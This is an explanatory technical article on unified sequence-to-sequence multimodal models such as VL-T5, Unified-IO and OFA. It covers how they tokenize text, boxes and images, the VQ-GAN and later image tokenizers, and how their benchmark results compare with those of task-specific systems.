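# Unified sequence-to-sequence multimodal models and their trade-offs against task-specific systems

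## What is a unified sequence-to-sequence model, and what was it meant to replace?

A unified sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that handles many tasks by converting one sequence into another. For example, the input might be a photograph, cut into a sequence of patches, followed by the question "What colour is the hydrant?" The output is then the word "yellow". If the question is replaced with an instruction to find the hydrant, the output is a short string of symbols that represents a place in the image. No part of the network is specific to either task. The symbols are tokens, which are items from a finite vocabulary. A token can represent a piece of a word, a coordinate or a small patch of a picture.

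Researchers developed the design in 2021 and 2022 as an alternative to specialist models, in which the architecture, training data or loss (the error score that training reduces) suits only one task. Specialist models were often very good at that task. Researchers have disagreed ever since about the benefits of replacing them and the drawbacks in accuracy, cost and control.

### The tasks

Common multimodal tasks require very different outputs for the same image, such as a photograph of a man in a blue shirt jumping over a yellow fire hydrant.

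| Task | What comes with the photograph | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Nothing, or "Describe the image" | "A man is jumping over a fire hydrant" |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | "What is the man jumping over?" | "fire hydrant" |
| Referring expressions | "the yellow fire hydrant" | A box round that one object |
| Detection | A set of categories | A labelled box round every person, hydrant and car |
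| Segmentation | A set of categories | The exact pixels of the man, the hydrant and so on |
| Depth estimation | Nothing | The distance from the camera at every pixel |
| Image generation | A written description, and no photograph | A new picture |

Understanding referring expressions is a form of grounding, which means linking words to the region of an image they describe. Semantic segmentation labels pixels by category, while instance segmentation also separates objects of the same category, such as two hydrants. Output sizes vary widely, from a one-word answer to the 307,200 numbers in a depth map for a 640 by 480 image. Much of the design of older systems was meant to handle this variation.

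### How researchers score them

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the metric for classification and, in a slightly adapted form, for VQA. Ten people answer each VQA question. A model's answer earns more credit the more of them gave the same answer, and full credit if about four or more did.

Researchers score predicted boxes and masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two squares 100 pixels wide are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. An offset of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33. Referring-expression benchmarks usually count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. A detection metric also has to penalise missed objects and false alarms, so researchers rank the predicted boxes by confidence and compute average precision (AP), which is high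 when correct boxes come first and few objects are missed.

Captions are usually scored with CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It counts shared runs of one to four words and gives less weight to phrases that are common across the dataset. The score is not a percentage, and values above 100 are ordinary. Captions score higher when they resemble what most people would write, so an accurate but unusual caption can score badly.

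Image generation has no single right answer. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image classifier and measures the distance between the statistics of the two sets. A lower FID is better. When they added noise, blur or black rectangles to images, the distance rose as the distortion increased. FID describes a whole set of images, so a low value does not show that any one picture matches its prompt.

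### Vision systems around 2020

The standard way to get several kinds of output was to share most of the network and split it at the end. He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017), in *Mask R-CNN*, gave the pattern its best-known form. A shared image network computes features, a second component proposes regions that may contain an object, and for each region separate branches predict a category, a correction to the box and a mask. These branches are task heads, extra layers that produce the output of one task. Each has its own loss, and training minimises the sum:

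$$L = L_{cls} + L_{box} + L_{mask}$$

This was less rigid than its later critics implied. With small changes, He and colleagues got the same system to estimate human poses by treating each body joint as a one-pixel mask. But someone had to design those changes, and every new label set needed new layers. *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems* (Gupta, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system with one head for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a classification dataset, and another for the 80 categories of COCO, a detection dataset. After training, it always outputs 1,080 kinds of confidence score and 80 classes of box, whatever the user wants to know.

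Following *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), most models that combined images with language also depended on an off-the-shelf object detector. The detector picked out a few dozen regions of the image, and the language side of the model received a feature vector for each region rather than the image itself. The usual detector recognized 1,600 object classes, and as the survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) points out, it could identify only the objects in its training data.

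The detector was also slow. In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) timed popular models and found that most of the region-based ones took about 900 milliseconds per input. Removing duplicate boxes class by class could take over 500 of those milliseconds. Their own model fed image patches straight to the main network and took about 15 milliseconds, partly because it used smaller images. Researchers had rarely noticed the delay, because they computed the regions once and stored them before training.

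But models with an object detector scored higher on the VQA benchmark. The best version of Kim and colleagues' model scored 71.3, against 72.7 for UNITER, a typical region-based model, and 76.0 for VinVL, the strongest in their comparison. They argued that VQA questions tend to be about objects, so the task is easier for a model that receives objects already detected.

The heads limited what a model could output. Researchers commonly treated VQA as a choice among 3,129 frequent answers, so a model could not give any other answer. They also adapted a separate copy of the model to each dataset, which produced what Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, called "a menagerie of independent task-specific models". Each copy could do only its own task, such as answering questions, locating phrases or retrieving images.

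### How a sequence model works

The alternative came from language processing, and from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates all the vectors layer by layer. Its central operation, self-attention, replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence:

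$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, x_j$$

The weight $w_{i,j}$ is large when a learned comparison scores token $j$ as relevant to token $i$. The operation works on any vectors, so they can come from patches of an image as well as from words.

An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the whole input, and each position can use information from every other. The decoder then generates the output using the encoder's result. A decoder-only model has a single stack that treats input and output as one long sequence, where each position can normally use information only from earlier positions.

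Both kinds of model generate output by autoregressive decoding. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A long output therefore takes many steps, and an early mistake stays in the sequence and can affect later tokens.

Training needs only one loss for all of this, the cross-entropy. For an input text $x$, an image $v$ and a correct output $y$, it is

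$$L = -\sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, v)$$

that is, the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, each conditioned on the correct tokens before it. If the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. A perfect prediction gives zero. The formula stays the same whether the tokens spell a caption or encode a box.

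### From T5 to VL-T5

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) showed that one format could cover a wide range of language tasks. Its model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, and a short prefix identifies the task. For example, the input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." To classify whether one sentence implies another, the model writes the word "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". It could also write a word that isn't a valid label, such as "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues counted any such output as wrong, though they never observed one.

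Some tasks were harder to fit into this format. One dataset requires a similarity score between 1 and 5, so the researchers rounded the scores to steps of 0.2 and had the model write the number as text, which reduced a continuous scale to 21 possible strings. In another, the task is to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. They had the model write the correct noun instead, but examples with the answer "false" don't reveal that noun, so they had to drop about half of the training set.

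They also compared architectures using the same amount of computation. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the encoder-decoder scored 83.3 and a plain decoder-only model scored 74.7. Allowing each input position in the decoder-only model to use the whole input, rather than only the text before it, raised its score to 81.8, so this restriction caused most of the gap. The encoder-decoder also had twice as many parameters, but a version that shared them between its halves scored only half a point lower. Most large language models since then have still been decoder-only.

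Cho, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation*, extended T5 to images to create VL-T5. The encoder receives the text together with 36 image regions. The vector for each region combines its visual features, its box coordinates, an image number and a region number. The region numbers are also tokens in the vocabulary, so the model can identify a region by outputting its token. For example, given the input "visual grounding: yellow fire hydrant", the correct output is the token for region 3. Given "caption region:" followed by that token, the correct output is "yellow fire hydrant". The model also answers visual questions by generating text, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers.

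The results were close to those of models with task heads, and usually a little lower. VL-T5 scored 70.3 on VQA against 72.9 for UNITER, and 71.3 against 74.5 on referring expressions, although UNITER had trained on 4 million images and VL-T5 on 180,000. A more controlled comparison kept the VL-T5 network and changed only how it produced answers. On questions whose best answer was not among the usual 3,129 candidates, writing the answer as text scored 13.1, nearly double the very low 7.1 for choosing from the list. On the other questions, about 94 percent of the test, writing the answer as text scored 71.4 and choosing from the list 70.2.

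The approach failed badly when Cho and colleagues applied it to BART, another language model, which scored only 22.4 on referring expressions. They suspected that BART had memorised where objects appeared in the training sequences.

VL-T5 also still depended on an object detector, so it could locate an object only by choosing among boxes the detector had already drawn. If the detector missed the hydrant, no token could represent it. A year later, *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) removed the detector by adding coordinates to the vocabulary.

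### One architecture, one set of weights, one interface

People call all of these systems "unified", but they differ in whether they use the same architecture, weights or interface across tasks. The architecture is the design of the network. The weights are the numbers it learns in training, and two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights. The interface is the form in which the model takes in tasks and gives answers.

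| System | Architecture | Weights | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-in-1 | Shared body, six task heads | One set for 12 datasets | Separate outputs |
| GPV-1 | Shared | One set | Text instructions in; separate heads for text and boxes |
| T5 and VL-T5 in their main results | Shared | A separate set per task | Shared: one output sequence |

GPV-1, built by Gupta and colleagues, has an output head for each kind of output rather than each task, so a new task that needs a bounding box can use the existing box head. In *Multimodal Foundation Models*, Li, Gan and colleagues (2023) call this approach functionality unification and contrast it with the input-output unification of models that write everything as one sequence.

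VL-T5's main scores come from fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, on one task at a time. Seven tasks therefore required seven full copies of the weights. Unified-IO, in 2022, was designed to share all three things across a far wider range of tasks.

### The claims for unification

The first argument is that unified models reduce engineering work. Cho and colleagues wrote that adding a task only requires rewriting its inputs and outputs as text, with no new layers or loss. This benefit comes from the shared interface, so it holds even if every task keeps its own weights. Somebody still has to devise the text format, though, and a format can have drawbacks, as T5's discarded training examples show. Saving storage, by contrast, requires shared weights. Lu and colleagues replaced 12 models totalling 3 billion parameters with one of 270 million.

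A second claim is that tasks can share training data. Lu and colleagues noted that locating a "small red vase" and answering "What color is the small vase?" draw on the same concepts, so labels for one task ought to help with the other. But every test image in RefCOCO, a referring-expression dataset, also appears in the training or validation images of the main VQA dataset. A model trained on both could therefore learn about test images during training, so Lu and colleagues removed about 11 percent of their training data to prevent this.

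Pooling data from several tasks can lead to transfer, where training on one task improves another, or interference, where it makes another worse. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, joint training (one set of weights trained on several tasks at once) raised the average score by 2.05 points and improved 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception was retrieving COCO images from captions, which got worse by about one point. Their model had six task heads, so the result supports sharing weights but doesn't show whether outputs should share a format. VL-T5, which has a single text output, did slightly worse on all seven of its tasks when they shared one set of weights.

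The most ambitious claim is that these models can perform tasks they weren't designed for. GPV-1 could handle referring expressions zero-shot, here meaning without any referring-expression examples in training. But it had already learned to follow instructions such as "Find all instances of dogs" on images from the same COCO collection. Handling "the man wearing a green shirt" was a real but small step from there, because the model could already output boxes and follow written requests. Wang and colleagues likewise reported that OFA could carry out unseen tasks from new instructions. A shared interface lets users give the model a new request but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, whereas a fixed set of heads at least makes it clear which requests a model can't take.

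## How can words, boxes, masks and images share one vocabulary?

An autoregressive model can output only the tokens in its vocabulary. If it has to draw boxes and pictures as well as write sentences, it needs tokens for positions and for pieces of images. Lu, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Unified-IO*, built one vocabulary for an unusually wide range of outputs:

| Kind of token | Number | What it represents |
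|---|---|---|
| Text | 32,152 | A word or part of a word |
| Location | 1,000 | A position along one side of an image |
| Image | 16,384 | A small patch of a picture |
| Total | 49,536 | |

At every step the model computes a probability for each of the 49,536 tokens, whatever the task. It can therefore output a location token in the middle of a caption, so it has to learn from examples which kind of token belongs where.

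The vocabulary mainly matters for outputs. Unified-IO takes in a photograph as up to 576 patches and converts each patch directly into a vector, without assigning it a token. Coding a picture as tokens loses some detail, but this affects only the pictures the model produces.

### Text

Text tokens are subwords. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so "hydrant" might become "hydr" and "ant". About 32,000 tokens are enough to spell almost any English word.

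A model that can write any word is awkward to test on a benchmark with a fixed list of labels, because it may write a synonym of the correct label. For image classification, Lu and colleagues therefore computed the probability of every label in the dataset and chose the most likely one.

### Points and boxes

Coordinates are continuous, so they have to be rounded before they can become tokens. Unified-IO follows the scheme that *Pix2Seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) used for object detection. It divides each side of the image into equal bins and numbers each bin.

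For example, suppose that an image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with 1,000 bins per axis. Each bin is then 0.64 pixels wide and 0.48 pixels high. A box has its top left corner at (100, 60) and its bottom right corner at (300, 240). Dividing by the bin size and rounding down gives:

| Coordinate | Calculation | Token | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 / 0.64 = 156.25 | 156 | 99.84 |
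| Top | 60 / 0.48 = 125 | 125 | 60 |
| Right | 300 / 0.64 = 468.75 | 468 | 299.52 |
| Bottom | 240 / 0.48 = 500 | 500 | 240 |

The box becomes the sequence 156, 125, 468, 500, followed by a text label such as "fire hydrant". Both axes use the same 1,000 tokens, and a token's position in the sequence determines which axis it refers to. The left edge is off by 0.16 pixels and the right edge by 0.48. The error is always less than one bin width, and rounding to the nearest bin edge instead of down would halve the maximum error.

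An error of half a pixel is trivial for a box 200 pixels wide, but it is 5 percent of the width of a box 10 pixels wide. The table below gives the IoU between the true box and its coded version when the model chooses every token correctly, both for the box above and for a 10 by 10 pixel box with the same top left corner.

| Bins per axis | 200 by 180 pixel box | 10 by 10 pixel box |
|---|---|---|
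| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.994 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

With 100 bins, the small box would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5 and count as a miss, although the model had made no mistake.

In practice, it's easy to add enough bins. Chen and colleagues pointed out that 600 bins represent a 600 by 600 image without error, and found that 500 were sufficient for detection in images up to 640 pixels long. Unified-IO shrinks its input images to 384 by 384 pixels, so its 1,000 bins are finer than the pixels it receives. For very small objects, the input resolution is probably a bigger problem than the rounding.

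Another drawback of the tokens is that cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the correct token is 156, a model that favours 157 gets the same penalty as one that favours 900, as long as both give 156 the same probability. A sequence model therefore has to learn from data that 156 and 157 are neighbours, whereas detectors with a box head usually train on a loss that is smaller for near misses.

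Other sparse outputs reuse the same tokens. A human pose is a list of 17 joints, each with two location tokens and a visibility label.

### How a VQ-GAN turns a picture into codes

A model could in principle output a picture pixel by pixel, but a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels. Self-attention compares every pair of positions, which would mean over 4 billion comparisons per layer. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, shortened the sequence with a separate network, the VQ-GAN (vector-quantized generative adversarial network). It has three parts:

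1. An encoder $E$ converts the image into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors.
2. A codebook holds a fixed number of learned vectors. The VQ-GAN replaces each vector in the grid with the nearest one in the codebook. The position of that entry in the codebook is the image code.
3. A decoder $G$ converts the grid of codebook vectors back into an image.

For a vector $\hat z_{ij}$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the second step is

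$$s_{ij} = \arg\min_k \lVert \hat z_{ij} - z_k \rVert$$

where $z_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook. Suppose that the vectors had only two numbers and the codebook only two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) is 0.22 from the first entry and 1.20 from the second, so it becomes the first entry's code. The difference of 0.22 is gone for good.

The encoder, codebook and decoder train together. The basic loss is

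$$L_{VQ} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[E(x)] - z_q \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_q] - E(x) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt one and $z_q$ is the grid of chosen codebook vectors. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. So the second term moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs, and the third moves the encoder's outputs towards the codebook entries. Choosing the nearest entry is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so training copies the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder as if the jump weren't there.

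Esser and colleagues made two changes to this loss so that images would still look good under heavy compression. They replaced the pixel-by-pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a trained image network computes from the original and rebuilt images. They also added a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real patches from rebuilt ones, and trained the VQ-GAN to make that harder. Both changes reward a rebuilt image for looking right, even if the blades of grass have moved slightly.

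After this training, a transformer can read the 256 codes row by row as a sequence and learn to predict them like words. To test whether this was better than predicting pixels, Esser and colleagues trained the same transformer both ways on small images with the same amount of computation. With codes, the FID improved by about 19 percent and generation was 14 times faster.

Unified-IO uses one of these VQ-GANs, already trained on ImageNet photographs, with 16,384 codebook entries. Choosing among 16,384 entries takes 14 bits, so the whole picture takes

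$$256 \times 14 = 3{,}584 \text{ bits} = 448 \text{ bytes}$$

An uncompressed 256 by 256 image with three colour values per pixel takes 196,608 bytes, about 439 times as much. The decoder has to fill in the missing detail using what it learned about photographs in general.

The decoder also qualifies the claim that everything goes through one model, because it is a separate network that Lu and colleagues left out of Unified-IO's parameter count. It serves every task that outputs an image, though, so it isn't a task head.

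### Dense maps as colour pictures

A depth map or a mask has a value for every pixel, so it already has the shape of an image. Lu and colleagues turned each kind into an ordinary colour picture and then coded it with the same VQ-GAN:

- **Depth** becomes a grey picture, in which the grey level gives the distance. If the full range were 10 metres, one step in an 8-bit picture would be about 4 centimetres.
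- **Surface normals**, the directions in which surfaces face, have x, y and z components, which become the red, green and blue values. Under a common convention, a wall that directly faces the camera comes out pale blue.
- **Segmentation** gives each object its own colour. To segment hydrants, for example, the model paints each hydrant in a different colour on a black background.

Segmentation colours are random, and when an image contains several classes, the text specifies the colour for each class. Permanent colours would have required a fixed list of classes, and with a long list some colours would have been almost identical.

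The VQ-GAN needed no changes for any of this. A depth map with 65,536 values takes 256 tokens, the same number as a photograph. Vision Banana, a much later image generator, also outputs its answers as colour-coded images.

Hand-written code must still convert each picture back into an answer. For depth, this code rescales the grey levels to distances. Masks need more work, because the decoder often produces slightly uneven colours and stray pixels. Lu and colleagues grouped similar colours and deleted any connected patch of fewer than 8 pixels. This removes specks, but it would also remove real objects that small.

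### What the codes lose

The loss from coding can be measured without the transformer by encoding a correct map, decoding it and scoring the result against the original. When Lu and colleagues did this for surface normals on the FrameNet dataset, the score was only 59.8. The codes are also the training targets, so even a model that predicted every code correctly would score 59.8, and further training on the task could not raise that limit. Lu and colleagues attributed the low score to the VQ-GAN, which had been trained on ImageNet and had never processed a surface normal map.

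The largest Unified-IO model scored 44.3 on surface normals in the GRIT benchmark, against 50.5 for a specialist model. The ceiling was above the specialist's score and well above Unified-IO's, so poor codes can't fully explain why Unified-IO scored lower than the specialist, although Lu and colleagues expected a better image tokenizer to raise its score considerably. I would expect the VQ-GAN's training objective to have contributed too, because it rewards detail that looks plausible, while a surface normal has to be correct.

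Representing a box in the shared vocabulary introduces a rounding error with a known maximum, which shrinks as the number of bins grows. The error in encoding an image depends on the image and on the tokenizer's training data, and nobody can calculate it in advance.

### Image tokenizers up to 2026

For photographs, researchers usually measure the loss by reconstruction FID (rFID), the FID between a set of images and their rebuilt versions. rFID has fallen considerably since the VQ-GAN. The later figures in this table come from a comparison in *MoETok* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), and all are for 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images.

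| Tokenizer | Year | Codes per image | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-GAN, 1,024 entries | 2020 | 256 | 7.94 |
| VQ-GAN, 16,384 entries | 2020 | 256 | 4.98 |
| TiTok | 2024 | 32 | 2.21 |
| GigaTok | 2025 | 256 | 0.81 |
| UniTok | 2025 | 256 × 8 | 0.38 |
| MoETok | 2026 | 256 | 0.76 |

MoETok has a codebook of about 8,000 entries, half the size of Unified-IO's, so it encodes an image in slightly fewer bits. Its much lower rFID must come from better networks and training. The tokenizer is also large, with 505 million parameters active for each token.

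TiTok, GigaTok and MoETok are one-dimensional tokenizers. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024) introduced the approach with TiTok. The encoder uses a set of learned query vectors, each of which can gather information from the whole image, instead of coding each square of a grid. A code therefore doesn't have to represent a particular patch, and the number of codes can vary. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the largest model's rFID improved from 6.6 with 32 codes to 2.5 with 256. Fewer codes require fewer decoding steps but lose detail.

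Recognising an image and rebuilding it seem to depend on largely different codes. In a shorter training run of MoETok, Guo and colleagues found 20 "content" queries, whose attention followed the objects in each image, and 236 "detail" queries, whose attention mostly stayed on the same regions. A simple classifier that used only the 20 content queries was 76 percent accurate, slightly better than one that used all 256. But the decoder could not rebuild images from those 20 alone, while the other 236 gave an rFID of 2.08, against 1.37 for the full set.

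UniTok gets its low rFID differently, by describing each position with eight codes from separate small codebooks. In a fairly direct test of this idea, *DualToken* (2025) lowered a tokenizer's rFID from 0.39 to 0.25 by switching it to UniTok's method. *PrimiTok* (2026) develops the method further by discouraging the small codebooks from duplicating one another. The drawback is that the language model needs some extra mechanism to predict several codes per position instead of one token. *UniWeTok* (2026) goes further still, with a binary codebook of size $2^{128}$. No model could compute a separate probability for each of those codes, so they can't simply be added to a word vocabulary.

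Tokenizers with one ordinary codebook have also improved. *MergeTok* (2026) reports an rFID of 0.78 with 16,384 entries, or 0.48 when trained with a stronger discriminator, and *IDEAL* (2026) reports 0.61. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports 0.67, better than the continuous tokenizer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Small differences between these numbers don't mean much, since the training set-ups differ.

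A lower rFID also doesn't guarantee a better unified model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained the same small language model with different tokenizers and then tested it on both image generation and VQA:

| Change to the tokenizer | rFID | Generation score | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaTok with a stronger discriminator | 0.81 → 0.51 | 0.720 → 0.720 | 52.3 → 51.3 |
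| One-codebook UniTok with training on meaning | 1.86 → 2.23 | 0.670 → 0.690 | 57.2 → 61.3 |

The first change improved the rebuilt images but not the model. The second improved the model at both tasks, although it made the rebuilt images worse. "Training on meaning" here means adding a loss that ties an image's codes to its caption, and Li and colleagues found that this made the codes more informative about words for objects. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size in large systems.

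With some image tokenizers, the model became slightly worse at predicting text, although the text data was identical. The difference largely disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped training the model to predict image codes.

Codebook size involves a similar compromise. Among three versions of one tokenizer, the one with the largest codebook (16,384 entries) gave the best results on generation and VQA, but the 8,192-entry version's codes were easier to predict after adjusting for vocabulary size. Li and colleagues left out a version with 262,144 entries because its codebook would have been much larger than the language model's text vocabulary, which might have made training difficult.

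All of these rFID figures are for photographs. They don't measure how well a 2026 tokenizer would rebuild a depth map or a surface normal map, so we can't use them to estimate how far Unified-IO's ceiling of 59.8 would rise. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey of visual coding, still describes continuous tokenizers as losing less information than discrete ones, and some unified models now predict images as continuous values without a codebook.

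## How does OFA handle image, text and grounding tasks with one design?

OFA, short for "One For All", is a transformer that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs words, location tokens or image codes. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba released it in early 2022, a few months before Unified-IO. Unlike Unified-IO, it doesn't produce depth maps or masks, but it beat the best models of the time on several benchmarks. This was early evidence that a model without task-specific heads could be as accurate as one with them.

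### Three aims

Wang and colleagues wanted OFA to be task-agnostic, so that every task would take the same form in pretraining and afterwards, without new layers. They also wanted it to be modality-agnostic, with a single representation for text, images and boxes across all tasks. Their third aim was "task comprehensiveness", or training on enough different tasks for the model to generalise to new ones.

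These aims were a response to the task heads and object detectors of earlier models, and to the common practice of using different losses for pretraining and fine-tuning.

OFA is only partly modality-agnostic. Its modalities share a transformer and a vocabulary, but images first pass through an image network that text doesn't use. Like Unified-IO, OFA also needs a separate VQ-GAN decoder to generate images.

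### Architecture and training data

The image network is the first three blocks of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. It produces one vector for each 16 by 16 pixel patch, so a 480 by 480 image becomes 900 vectors. The encoder processes these together with the instruction, and the decoder generates the output. The ResNet is trained along with the transformer, unlike the object detectors in older systems.

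OFA has five versions. The smallest has 33 million parameters, with four encoder and four decoder layers. The largest has 930 million, with 24 encoder and 12 decoder layers.

All five versions of OFA started from pretrained language models. Two used the weights of BART, which had done badly on referring expressions in the VL-T5 experiments. For the other three, Wang and colleagues first trained language models in the same way as BART. After fine-tuning, the BART-based OFA-Large scored 86.6 on a referring-expression test. The switch from region numbers to coordinates may explain the improvement, although much else had changed too.

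Wang and colleagues emphasised that OFA used only 20 million image-text pairs, all from public datasets. Two of its strongest rivals, SimVLM and Florence, used 1.8 billion and 900 million. The comparison slightly favours OFA, because it also trained on 36 million images without text, 3 million images with labelled objects and 140 gigabytes of plain text. Many of its pairs also came from datasets that people had carefully labelled for a particular task, and each of these pairs is more useful for training than a captioned image from the web.

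### The eight pretraining tasks

OFA trained on eight tasks at once. Two of the rows below share their data with the row above.

| Task | Instruction | Output | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | "What does the image describe?" | A caption | 15.25 million pairs |
| Image-text matching | "Does the image describe" a given caption? | "Yes" or "No" | Same pairs |
| Visual question answering | The question itself | An answer | 2.92 million questions |
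| Grounding | "Which region does the text" describe? | Four location tokens | 3.20 million regions |
| Grounded captioning | "What does the region describe?", with four location tokens | A description | Same regions |
| Detection | "What are the objects in the image?" | A box and label for each object | 3.00 million images |
| Image infilling | "What is the image in the middle part?" | Image codes for the hidden centre | 36.27 million images |
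| Text infilling | A passage with parts missing | The restored text | 140 gigabytes |

Some of these tasks need no new labels. For image-text matching, Wang and colleagues made the "No" examples by swapping in a random caption. For image infilling, they covered the middle of a picture and used the codes for the covered part as the correct output.

OFA's developers also divided one dataset of region descriptions by region size. Regions larger than 16,384 pixels, the area of a 128 by 128 square, became captioning examples, and smaller ones became grounding examples. This gave the model more practice at locating small things.

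Each training batch contained 2,048 image-text, 512 text-only, 256 detection and 256 image-infilling examples. The five tasks that link images with language therefore made up two-thirds of the batch.

The eight tasks don't include generating a picture from a caption. OFA learned to output image codes through image infilling, but it had to be fine-tuned specifically to generate pictures from captions.

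### One photograph, three training examples

The photograph of the man and the hydrant can illustrate how this works. Suppose that the hydrant's box is 156, 125, 468, 500 in location tokens, as in the earlier calculation. The photograph can then provide three training examples:

| Task | Text given with the photograph | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Which region does the text "yellow fire hydrant" describe? | 156, 125, 468, 500 |
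| Grounded captioning | What does the region describe? region: 156, 125, 468, 500 | yellow fire hydrant |
| Question answering | What colour is the hydrant? | yellow |

The first two are the same fact with the input and output exchanged. A specialist system would typically use a box head with a box loss for the first, a text decoder for the second and a classifier for the third. OFA uses the cross-entropy loss for all three. With $v$ for the photograph and $s$ for the instruction, the loss for the grounding example is

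$$L = -\log P(156 \mid v, s) - \log P(125 \mid 156, v, s) - \log P(468 \mid 156, 125, v, s) - \log P(500 \mid 156, 125, 468, v, s)$$

For the question, the loss is just $-\log P(\text{yellow} \mid v, s)$. Both losses update the same transformer, and can do so in the same training step because each batch mixes the tasks.

OFA also shares weights between its token embeddings and its output layer. The vector that represents location token 156 in an instruction therefore helps determine how likely the model is to output that token. Training the model to describe regions could in principle make it better at locating them, and vice versa.

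### Results in 2022

The table compares OFA's main results with the best earlier results that Wang and colleagues listed. OFA's results are for its largest version, except those for ImageNet and image generation, which are for OFA-Large (472 million parameters).

| Benchmark | OFA | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| VQA, accuracy | 82.0 | 80.4 (Florence) |
| RefCOCO testA, boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | 94.03 | 90.42 (UNICORN) |
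| COCO captions, CIDEr | 145.3 | 143.3 (SimVLM) |
| COCO captions, CIDEr after reinforcement learning | 154.9 | 145.5 (LEMON) |
| Visual entailment, accuracy | 91.2 | 86.3 (SimVLM) |
| Image generation on COCO, FID (lower is better) | 10.5 | 12.2 (GLIDE) |
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 85.6 | 86.3 (BEiT-L) |

The VQA and RefCOCO results are the most convincing. On RefCOCO, OFA was 3.6 points ahead of UNICORN, which also wrote boxes as text, and 4.5 ahead of MDETR, a specialist model with detector-style output. Size helped a good deal. On VQA, the 33-million-parameter version scored 70.4, about the same as VL-T5, and the 182-million-parameter version scored 78.1.

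OFA's caption score of 154.9 comes from reinforcement learning that rewarded high CIDEr scores, so the model trained directly on the metric. LEMON had done the same, which makes the comparison fair, but OFA's extra 9.6 points don't necessarily mean better captions.

In visual entailment, the model decides whether a premise supports a statement. Wang and colleagues gave OFA a written premise as well as the image. Even the smallest OFA scored 85.2, above every listed rival except SimVLM, but it trailed nearly all of them on VQA. The written premise probably explains much of the difference.

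For image generation, OFA was fine-tuned on COCO captions. It generated 24 pictures for each test caption, and another model, CLIP, was used to select the best match. Some competing systems selected from 60 or 512 pictures.

OFA also did well on text-only tasks. Across six GLUE tasks, it beat the text-only model DeBERTa on two and was within a point of it on the other four. SimVLM was far behind on most of them, scoring 83.4 on the inference task MNLI against OFA's 90.2. This suggests that adding images and bounding boxes to a language model needn't badly hurt its performance on language tasks, at least if plain text stays in the training data.

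### A separate copy for each benchmark

None of these results came from a single set of weights. Wang and colleagues started from the pretrained model and fine-tuned a new copy for each benchmark, with different settings:

| Benchmark | Further training | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 40,000 steps of 512 examples | Images enlarged to 640 pixels; answers limited to the usual 3,129 |
| RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg | About 10 passes through each dataset | Images enlarged to 512 pixels; output limited to four tokens |
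| COCO captions | 2 passes, then 3 with reinforcement learning | Reward for CIDEr |
| Image generation | About 50 passes, then 5,000 steps with reinforcement learning | Reward for matching the caption, as scored by CLIP |
| ImageNet | 32 passes | Blended training images |
| GLUE | 5, 7 or 10 passes per task | Best settings chosen for each task |

With visual entailment and a text summarisation benchmark, this comes to 15 sets of weights and about 13 billion parameters.

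These copies weren't interchangeable. Captioning and ImageNet used the same instruction, "What does the image describe?", but the caption copy should answer with a sentence and the ImageNet copy with one of 1,000 labels. A single model would have no way to determine which of these the user wanted.

The sequence format also made some standard techniques awkward. Image classifiers often train on blends of two pictures labeled, for example, 70 percent dog and 30 percent cat. A sequence model needs one definite output, so Wang and colleagues ran the decoder twice, once for each label, and took a weighted sum of the two losses.

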